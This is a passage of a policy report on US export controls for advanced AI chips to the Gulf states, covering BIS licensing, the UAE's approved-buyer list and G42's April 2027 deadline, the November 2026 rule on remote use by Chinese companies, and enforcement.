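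Licensing each order separately works for a company buying a few servers but is cumbersome for a data center that installs thousands of chips in stages. So in October 2024, BIS opened its "validated end user" program to data centers. BIS reviews an operator and its security once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a separate license each time.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then required a license for chip exports to every country, with exceptions based on how much Washington trusted the destination and the buyer. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It also argues that because developers need very large clusters to train the most advanced models, a government can influence where that training happens by controlling where the chips go.

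Eighteen places, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan, received easy access. China and other D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial. The Gulf states were in the large middle group, together with countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland. A buyer in the middle group had several ways to obtain chips:

- **Small purchases:** One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s.
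- **The country allocation:** BIS would presume approval until the country had received 790 million TPP, counted over 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. That is about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 GB300s.
- **Government assurances:** A country could double its allocation by giving the United States security commitments.
- **American and allied operators:** An approved company could build in the Gulf, but could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one such country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.
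- **Local operators:** A company such as G42 could seek approval as a "national validated end user", which came with its own, larger limit.

The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. BIS announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, so no country ever had to stay within its allocation.

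This removed the ceiling on Gulf chip purchases but not the need for a license, because BIS continued to enforce the older license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. BIS did not change the text of the regulations for another eighteen months, and in the meantime exporters had to know which parts to ignore. In August 2026, the application instructions still included steps for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation.

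The most serious confusion was over whether exporters still needed a license to send the most powerful chips to Chinese companies abroad. Crowell & Moring (2026) trace it to a drafting choice in the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for those chips into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS said that it did. BIS also said that legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

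This mattered most in countries outside the D groups, such as Singapore and Malaysia, where a Chinese subsidiary might have bought chips without a license. Shipments to the Gulf already required one because of their destination.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. BIS kept a few pieces, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips (according to Morrison Foerster) and an exception for companies that manufacture or store chips. For the Gulf states other than the UAE, the basic requirement is much as it was in November 2023.

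### The licenses granted

The Export Control Reform Act keeps license applications confidential, so the public usually learns of a license only when Commerce or the company announces it. The three best-known Gulf recipients are Microsoft, G42 and Humain.

Microsoft received licenses to ship chips to the UAE under both Biden and Trump. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the Biden-era licenses had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. In September 2025, Commerce approved GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft compared the chips by total processing performance (TPP), that would be about 5,000 GB300s.

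The approvals for G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 were much larger. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the limit as an amount of computing power, which implies that the companies could choose a different mix of chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce said BIS "is engaging with" the companies about these requirements, so some details may still have been open at the time.

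At a TPP of 60,000 each, 35,000 GB300s total 2.1 billion TPP. The table compares this with the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule and other quantities, using the earlier estimate of 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip. It counts each GPU as one GB300. Nvidia also uses the name for a module containing two GPUs, so if Commerce counted modules, the approvals were twice as large.

| Quantity | TPP | Equivalent in GB300s | Power |
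|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE, September 2025 | 300 million | 5,000 | 10–15 MW |
| Allocation per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 13,000 | 26–40 MW |
| Allocation doubled by assurances | 1.6 billion | 26,000 | 53–79 MW |
| G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 2.1 billion | 35,000 | 70–105 MW |
| National validated end user, over two years | 5.1 billion | 84,000 | 170–250 MW |
| Preliminary US-UAE agreement, each year | 30 billion | 500,000 | 1,000–1,500 MW |

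In November 2025, G42 and Humain each received permission for 2.7 times what the abandoned Biden rule would have allocated to its whole country over three years. That comparison overstates how generous the Trump administration's policy was, because the Biden rule would also have let a local company that passed the security review buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, by the White House's count. If those were H100s, as figures elsewhere in the rule suggest, the limit was more than twice what either company received. The two policies differed more in their ultimate ambitions, since a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could hardly have fitted within any of the Biden limits.

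The approvals are also small compared with the companies' plans. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, so G42's approval covered a third to a half of that number. Humain's covered about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it said it planned to buy.

BIS put G42 on the list of approved buyers in July 2026, at least temporarily, so G42 has since depended less on licenses. MGX did not receive the same exemption, but BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. This is a strong signal to the reviewers, but each shipment still needs a license, and the other departments can object.

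### The other five Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman remain in D:4, and none has an equivalent of the UAE's list. Every shipment of the most powerful chips to them needs a license, including shipments to their governments. The November 2026 rule did not change this.

American companies get no exemption there either. BIS added five countries in November, including Malaysia and Singapore, because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", yet an American cloud company can send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter reports the shipment. The same company needs a license for Bahrain, where Amazon already has data centers. The difference probably reflects the order in which BIS wrote the rules more than any judgment that Bahrain is riskier.

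Saudi Arabia is in the best position of the five because Humain already has a large approval and the support of a government-to-government agreement. Humain's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs would fit within the 35,000 approved in 2025, but only if it has not committed those chips to other sites, such as its planned data center with xAI. The larger deployments it expects from mid-2027 would almost certainly need new licenses. Commerce's November 2025 statement named no company in Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman. Licenses are confidential, so buyers there may have received some in 2026 without an announcement.

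BIS could change any of these countries' status quickly. The rule that moved the UAE to A:5 took effect the day it was released, without a public comment period, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure. BIS justified the move by citing the UAE's defense partnership with the United States, its investment in the American economy and its export control system. Saudi Arabia could make a similar case on defense and investment. Its case on export controls may be harder to make, since BIS credited the UAE with years of work on its controls and has an export control officer stationed there.

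## The list of approved buyers in the UAE

Since July 10, 2026, the UAE government, two Emirati companies and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a US export license. BIS named them in Supplement No. 8, a list it added to the EAR that day. Other buyers in the country still need a license. Approved buyers may receive an unlimited number of chips, according to Eastland and King's *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. The two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, will lose their approval on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends or renews it.

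### What changed for the country as a whole

The rule relaxed US controls on the UAE as a country but kept the license requirement for AI chips. According to the Federal Register, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:4 and D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and added it to A:5, the most favored group. Most A:5 countries belong to international groups that coordinate export controls, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the UAE belongs to none of the four listed in the EAR.

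Exporters of goods other than chips can now make fuller use of seven license exceptions when shipping to the UAE. Previously, for example, an American manufacturer could not use the temporary-exports exception to display a drone at an Emirati defense show if the drone was subject to missile-technology controls. BIS also lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's own drone programs, according to its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The agency expects the wider exceptions to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

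Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access to license exceptions, while the underlying license requirements mostly remain. This corrects some press reports that described military goods, satellites and AI chips as now license-free for the whole country.

To keep the license requirement for the most powerful chips, BIS announced that it would enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations, for the UAE. The weaker "b" chips had no worldwide requirement, so BIS added the UAE to the regulation by name, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

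### Who is on the list

| Buyers | Chips without a license | License Exception STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | No end date |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No end date |

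Exporters don't need a license to ship chips to an approved buyer. For some other goods the license requirement still applies, but License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets exporters ship without applying for a license if they meet certain conditions, such as keeping records and obtaining a signed statement from the recipient beforehand. STA covers military items that Commerce controls, some commercial satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for uses such as oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power.

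The American companies can use STA to equip their data centers with thermal imaging cameras and other security equipment, but Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that G42 and Core42 cannot. So G42 may need a license for the cameras at its data centers, even though it can import any number of Nvidia's best chips without one.

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors and grantees. Mubadala, which the government of Abu Dhabi owns, would need a license or its own place on the list. The rule does not specify whether "government agencies of the UAE" include those of the individual emirates. This could matter in Abu Dhabi, whose government is itself a large buyer of technology.

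Subsidiaries of the American companies are approved automatically, but the entry for G42 names only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has a separate entry. An exporter selling to another G42 subsidiary should probably assume it needs a license.

Even if the company paying for the chips is on the list, the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the shipment) and every end user must be on it too, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. If G42 ordered servers for an unlisted Emirati bank to install in its own building, the exporter would need a license. Stargate UAE avoids this problem because G42, which is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate it, are all on the list.

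A bank that only rented the chips over a network would probably not count as an end user, since BIS has long held that selling computing power remotely is not an export. The EAR's restrictions on particular uses still apply, so an exporter would need a license if it knew that an approved buyer would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence.

### How a company joins the list

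Any company operating in the UAE may ask to join, including a subsidiary of an American company. It sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion, which is normally a way for companies to ask how the EAR apply to them. The procedure is then short:

1. Within 30 days, the Secretary of Commerce decides, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision can cover chips, STA or both.
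2. Within another 5 days, BIS tells the company the result.
3. If the answer is yes, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the list. The rule sets no deadline for finishing it.

BIS says it will judge requests for STA case by case, considering US national security and foreign policy interests as well as the company's compliance capabilities and record. It gives no separate test for chips and does not say what a request should contain. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) suggests submitting documents on the applicant's compliance program, its corporate structure and its intended use of the goods.

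The procedure names three officials, but Marco Rubio holds two of the posts, so in practice Howard Lutnick decides after consulting Rubio. The rule does not name the Departments of Defense and Energy, so Commerce may consult them but does not have to. The Defense Department can therefore contest a license for one server going to an unlisted Emirati company, but it has no formal say over whether G42 may buy 100,000 servers.

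It is unclear how far the other departments agreed to the original list. In August 2026, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick whether State, Energy and Defense had signed off on the UAE's new status or whether Commerce had acted alone. They also requested any records of dissent (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). BIS issued the rule as "not significant", which usually exempts a regulation from the review in which the White House budget office shows drafts to other departments. The departments may still have discussed it elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had raised the matter with the White House after the Iran war began, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

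### The April 2027 deadline

Under the regulation, G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of the regulation, the two companies will have to apply through the ordinary procedure to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Egan and colleagues give the deadline as April 10, but the rule's text has April 6.

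The regulation does not automatically extend the approval if G42 becomes a US company, so BIS would still have to publish an extension. BIS could also extend the approval without any change at G42.

The rule does not define "U.S. companies", and the phrase could mean at least three things:

- **Headquarters:** Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes it to mean that the companies must become "U.S.-headquartered". This would match the description of the eight American companies on the list.
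- **Ownership:** Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.
- **Incorporation:** The EAR define a related term, "U.S. person", to include any company organized under US law, whoever owns it. By that test, G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control.

These would give Washington very different amounts of influence over G42. American majority owners could replace the company's management and open its records to US officials. A Delaware registration would bring it under more US law but might change little about who runs it. BIS may have left the term vague to keep room for negotiation, though the rule includes no explanation.

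In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September, Bloomberg was reporting that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

TNW reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, G42 executives had also discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. Its investors already include Microsoft, which has a seat on the board, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, so a small additional sale would not obviously satisfy the condition. No deal had become public by early December, four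 months before the deadline.

If the talks fail, G42 and Core42 can apply to stay on the list as Emirati companies. To be sure of an answer by April 6, they would need to apply by about March 2, allowing 30 days for the decision and 5 for the notice. They could also go back to applying for licenses. The April 6 deadline gives G42 a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can pay for and install before then, since the rule does not limit the quantity.

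### MGX's license applications

BIS has promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. The promise has no end date and does not require MGX to become a US company.

BIS's promise is still weaker than a place on the list. MGX's suppliers must keep applying for licenses, and BIS could abandon the promise without amending the regulations because it made it in the preamble. However, the word "involving" is broad, so the promise may cover projects in which MGX, which mostly finances data centers, is an investor rather than the buyer of the chips.

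Latham & Watkins sees the arrangement as a sign that BIS may favor other Emirati companies through its licensing policy instead of listing them. That would be less visible, since the list is public but license applications are confidential.

### The same order from three buyers

Suppose G42, an Emirati company not on the list, and Microsoft's UAE subsidiary each order 10,000 GB300s. On the earlier estimates, the chips in each order would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. The table assumes that each buyer will receive and use the chips itself in the UAE and that no other restriction applies.

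| Buyer | Before July 10, 2026 | In December 2026 | After April 6, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | License needed | No license needed | License needed, unless BIS has extended or renewed G42's approval |
| Unlisted Emirati company | License needed | License needed | License needed, unless the company has joined the list |
| Microsoft's UAE subsidiary | License needed | No license needed | No license needed |

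Before July, G42 could have used its November 2025 approval for up to 35,000 GB300s, if enough of that allowance remained. Microsoft's September 2025 approval covered the equivalent of only about 5,000 GB300s, so Microsoft would have needed another license for at least half of its order.

An unlisted company gained nothing from the UAE's new status. Its supplier still has to apply to BIS, and a contested review can take 90 days or more. If the company plans to keep buying chips, it might do better to apply for a place on the list. Applicants are promised a decision within 30 days, and approval would cover later orders too.

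Whether G42 needs a license depends on when the chips ship. If it orders 10,000 chips in January 2027 and the supplier ships 6,000 by April 6, the remaining 4,000 will need a license unless BIS has acted. G42 might be able to use its 2025 license for them if that license is still valid and has enough unused allowance. G42 could keep the chips it has already received, but selling them or transferring them to another company in the UAE could require a license.

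### The arguments over the rule

BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its trade and defense partnership with the United States, its investment and its work on export controls. It also cited the May 2025 framework and said the UAE had since reaffirmed its commitments under it to invest in American AI infrastructure. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the UAE's ambassador said the decision advanced decades of cooperation. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the American chip company Cerebras, told Bloomberg that keeping allies within the American "technology ecosystem" was good policy. He has a commercial interest, since G42 has sought to buy Cerebras chips.

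Most of these are reasons to reward the UAE. Only the work on export controls directly concerns whether China could obtain or use the chips, and BIS offered little evidence about it. BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and noted that the bureau has an export control officer there. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks objected that Commerce had not shown that the UAE had ended its AI cooperation with China, and asked what had changed in the UAE's conduct. Their question about evidence is still valid, although they overstated the earlier restrictions by associating Country Groups D:3 and D:4 with arms embargoes, which D:5 marks.

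Eastland and King reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, called the UAE "a backdoor for China" and warned that the exports would worsen a shortage of AI chips in the United States. BIS said the rule would not hinder construction of American data centers but did not explain why. Emirati investment would not resolve the concern about a shortage, at least in the short term, because it pays for American data centers without increasing the number of chips that factories can make.

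Senator Elizabeth Warren also cited the risk of diversion to China and objected to the promise to MGX, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She and other Democrats link the rule to the Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon.

Just Security objects to the loss of the license conditions that Commerce had used to impose security requirements on G42 and to limit Chinese companies' remote access to its chips. Sales without a license carry no such conditions, and Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments to replace them. The November 2026 rule on remote use has since addressed part of the problem. But the July rule does not require G42 to count its chips, screen its staff or report to BIS, and nobody has published a binding agreement that does.

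Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the critical commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). G42 said in its own statement that it remained committed to "rigorous safeguards".

The company had described some of these safeguards before the rule. In February 2026, it announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system for securing American chips (The National, 2026). Al Kaissi said then that G42 planned to build "cryptographic accountability, and continuous transparency" into its computing infrastructure. That month, Jacob Helberg, an Under Secretary of State, told Congress that G42 had agreed to what he called an "unprecedented" arrangement, which would give American policymakers a way to check whether anyone was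 using its clusters in breach of US export rules.

If the monitoring works as Helberg described, American officials could learn more about G42's data centers than they would from ordinary license reports. But G42 announced the monitoring as a plan, and the July rule does not require it for approval. Until April 2027, G42 still has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs BIS to renew its approval. If BIS then makes the approval permanent without adding conditions, the US government will have less leverage to keep the monitoring in place.

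## Rules on remote use by Chinese companies

Since November 19, 2026, when BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR, a data center in the Gulf has needed a US license to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced AI chips to a Chinese company. The threshold is about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 760 of the older H100s. The requirement applies worldwide and almost certainly binds G42 and the other approved buyers in the UAE, even though they can import the chips without a license.

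### Renting instead of buying

Before the rule, US controls on AI chips mostly concerned who possessed them. A seller needed a license to sell 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Bahrain, and BIS would probably have refused it. But the subsidiary could rent the same number in someone else's data center, send its training data over the network and download the finished model, without the chips leaving their licensed location.

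According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS accepted this in principle in a 2009 advisory opinion on selling computing power over a network and reaffirmed that position in 2014. Both opinions came years before BIS began controlling AI chip exports.

A few narrower measures existed, but none set a general limit on what a Gulf data center could rent to an ordinary Chinese company. The EAR already restricted uses for weapons programs and Chinese military intelligence, and BIS could write limits on Chinese customers into individual licenses. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS never enforced, included a "red flag", or warning sign, for companies providing computing services to train certain advanced models for customers headquartered in specified countries. In January 2026, when BIS eased its policy on selling chips such as the H200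 to China, it required exporters to list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

### How the rule works

BIS imposed an end-use control, which requires a license for goods because of how they will be used. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (the EAR's measure of computing power) to covered customers. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export.

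The EAR define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoided finding out, so a supplier cannot rule out liability by never asking a data center about its Chinese customers.

The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule applies to direct and indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a broker who serves a Chinese company.

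**Later changes of use.** If a data center starts providing this much computing power to covered customers after its chips have arrived, whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, must get a license. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even to a party that had no role in the original sale. BIS can require the license because such a change counts as an in-country transfer.

**Foreign-made servers.** The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. That exemption does not apply here, so an American chip is still subject to the rule when it is built into a foreign-made server.

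BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

The rule appears not to cover data centers in the United States, since installing chips there involves neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent access to chips in Virginia without the license that the same arrangement would require in Abu Dhabi.

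### The threshold in chips

The table divides 12 million by each chip's TPP. The power estimate for GB300s uses the earlier figure of 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| GB300, counting each GPU | about 60,000 | about 200, drawing 0.4–0.6 MW |

TechCrunch, cited by Inquisitr, estimated the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and fewer than three racks reach the limit. G42's November 2025 license alone covered 175 times that much computing power.

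A customer at the threshold would struggle to train a leading model. At full speed, 760 H100s would need about 15 months to train the 500-billion-parameter model described in the first section, and chips run well below full speed in real training. Running a finished model is much easier. The same chips could in theory produce about 65 million 1,000-token answers a day from that model, enough for a substantial commercial service. The threshold therefore limits training more than everyday use, although BIS says it wants to control both.

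The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers", which are facilities connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 120 GB300s in Abu Dhabi and 120 in Dubai, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 14.4 million TPP and the operator needs a license. If the UAE spreads the 5-gigawatt campus across the country, as officials were considering in September, the separate sites might still count as one.

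Unconnected operators seem to have separate limits, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 190 GB300s from each of ten operators without anyone needing a license. It could not easily train one large model on those 1,900 chips, because training requires fast connections between chips. Connecting the sites well enough for training might also make them "linked".

### A Chinese subsidiary in Riyadh

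Suppose a Saudi operator has imported 5,000 GB300s under a US license. The Riyadh subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker asks to rent 300 of them to train driver-assistance software. Those 300 chips total 18 million TPP (300 × 60,000). The subsidiary is a Saudi company, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the operator needs a license before the service starts. The operator must also check its original import license, which may forbid Chinese customers altogether.

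Small changes to the contract would change the answer. The table assumes that the operator has no other covered customers and that no other restriction applies.

| What the subsidiary rents | Total TPP | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 150 GB300s at one site | 9 million | No |
| 300 GB300s at one site | 18 million | Yes |
| 150 GB300s at each of two linked sites | 18 million | Yes |
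| 150 GB300s now and 100 more next year | 9 million, then 15 million | Yes, before the increase |
| 300 GB300s through a Saudi reseller | 18 million | Yes, if the operator has "knowledge" of the real customer |
| 300 GB300s for an online store's recommendations | 18 million | No |

BIS will review applications for remote use case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling chips, since an application to sell 300 GB300s to the same subsidiary would face a presumption of denial. In practice, the reviewing departments may treat both kinds of application just as strictly.

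The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In this case, the operator would have to find out:

- **Ownership:** where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls any of the customer, directly or indirectly.
- **The actual user:** whether the customer will use the chips itself or pass the capacity on to someone else. Overseas data centers that serve companies in these countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).
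- **Quantity:** how much the customer and other covered companies already rent at this site and any linked ones.
- **Purpose:** what the customer will run, if the operator wants to rely on the exemption for recommender systems.

The ownership check covers more companies than the license requirement. A Dubai company with a 20% Chinese shareholder would not normally have a Chinese parent, so renting to it should not require a license. The operator still has to identify the stake and consider who really controls the company.

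### The deadlines

Data centers that provided this much computing power to covered customers before November 19, 2026 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Services that began later have no grace period. The rule itself is already in force, although Inquisitr reported that it takes effect in 90 days. A separate 30-day provision protects some shipments that were already on their way.

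Ninety days may be too short, because a contested license review can take longer. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision in February.

An operator that misses the deadline and continues the service will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would punish it mainly by withholding further chips. This is a serious threat to G42 and Humain because both plan to buy hundreds of thousands more chips, though it would do little to deter a company that already has all it needs.

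BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS will accept comments and may revise it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Operators may therefore have to apply for licenses before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

### What it means for the UAE

According to the preamble of the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, approval under Supplement No. 8 "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who will use an item and for what. One of them, in section 744.24, applies to data centers "wherever located". G42, Core42, the UAE government and the Emirati subsidiaries of Microsoft, Oracle and the other listed American companies therefore still need a license if they rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

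This conclusion comes from reading the two rules together. Morrison Foerster describes the new requirement as worldwide, which supports part of the conclusion, but it discusses data centers in general, not G42. BIS could create an exception for approved buyers, but that would reopen the gap in a country where those buyers may import unlimited numbers of chips.

G42 could lose license-free access for an entire site because of one large Chinese customer. The rule covers items going to a data center that serves covered customers above the threshold, apparently regardless of which chips those customers use. If G42 rented 300 GB300s to a Chinese company and then ordered 10,000 more for the same data center, a supplier that knew about the Chinese customer would, on a literal reading, need a license for all 10,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating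 the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

An application would also give the Departments of State, Defense and Energy a role in the decision again, since they could object to a license for G42's Chinese customers. The license requirement does not depend on G42's place on the list, so it will remain whatever BIS decides about that approval in April 2027.

The rule changes less for the other five Gulf states, where BIS could already restrict remote use through the conditions on each chip license. The rule gives BIS a common standard that applies even where an old license did not mention Chinese customers.

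BIS also warned governments that it would monitor countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List. The UAE has the most to lose from a downgrade, having joined the most favored group only in July.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

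BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. If a Chinese company cannot buy chips in Bahrain because it might use them to help China's military, it makes little sense to let it rent the same chips there. BIS argues that a company with access to enough computing power, wherever the chips are, can train and run models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It also says that advances in cloud computing have made remote access increasingly practical. This is a strong argument for some control on rentals, but it does not explain why the limit should be 12 million TPP rather than half or twice that.

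The threshold is one of the main issues that Morrison Foerster recommends raising in comments. One difficulty is whether it applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the covered countries, while its more detailed explanation refers to "an entity". A Gulf operator that rents 50 GB300s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies would be over the limit if BIS adds them together but far below it if BIS counts each company separately. A cautious operator would use the combined total.

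Another objection concerns earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts for those projects, but they could face penalties if BIS now maintains that some of the projects broke the rules. That risk might also discourage them from applying for a license, since applying would reveal the earlier service to BIS.

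Tracing ownership may be the hardest part in practice. A Chinese company can rent through a chain of companies in several countries, and business registries in the UAE generally do not publish the ultimate owners. A Chinese citizen could also own a Dubai company personally, in which case it would have no Chinese parent company. Large operators can hire investigators, but a small one may have little more than the customer's own statement. The exemption for recommender systems creates another problem, because the same chips can run a shopping site's recommendations one week and train a language model the next. The operator would have to monitor what its customers run, and those with confidential data may resist.

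Governments that host these data centers have to decide how much to help. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did "not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China. If G42 has kept that promise, it should lose little business under the rule, and the monitoring system it announced in February could help it prove its compliance to BIS. Humain has more questions to resolve because it is still looking for customers to fill the 3 gigawatts it wants to build by 2030.

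## How the rules are enforced

BIS enforces its chip rules mainly through exporters' records, inspections abroad and the threat of cutting off supply. It has an officer in the UAE but no police powers there, so it depends on companies and the Emirati government to allow inspections. American prosecutors have won guilty pleas over AI chips smuggled to China, and in December 2026 they expanded a much larger case. There appears to be no publicly proven case of AI chips reaching China through the Gulf.

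### Following a chip to Abu Dhabi

The seller makes the first check. When a Taiwanese factory has assembled a rack of 72 GB300s for G42, for example, the seller has to consider who will use the rack and for what, even though G42 is an approved buyer. Typical warning signs are a delivery address that belongs to a freight company, or a buyer with no data center. A new trading company in Dubai might show either sign, but G42 would not.

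BIS could use shipping records to find a server rack that went to the wrong place. Companies exporting from the United States normally report the goods, their value and the recipient in a government database, the Automated Export System, and BIS can compare these filings with its licenses. Exporters must also keep their records for five years. The database is in full use but covers only goods leaving the United States. A rack that goes straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi may never appear in it, and BIS would have to ask the seller for invoices or Taiwan for customs data.

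After a server rack arrives, BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which an official visits the site, looks for the goods and compares serial numbers with the paperwork. BIS also makes such visits before granting a license, to check that the buyer exists and could plausibly use what it ordered. According to the Federal Register, BIS's export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the country's ports and its new status. BIS does not appear to have published how many Gulf data centers it has inspected.

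If a company refuses or delays a visit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats that as evidence against it. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) cites evasive behavior that prevented checks or made them inaccurate as one reason for listing AR Sales, an Indian company, and gives a similar reason for listing Dentun Elektronik of Turkey. BIS also accused both companies of sending American goods to Russia.

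Reports required by a license could show that chips have gone missing between inspections. If a supplier shipped 10,000 chips and the operator can account for only 9,700, BIS can ask about the other 300. G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements with their November 2025 approvals, but the details are confidential. G42 does not have to report on chips it has imported under the July 2026 rule, so BIS may now know less about those chips than about G42's older ones.

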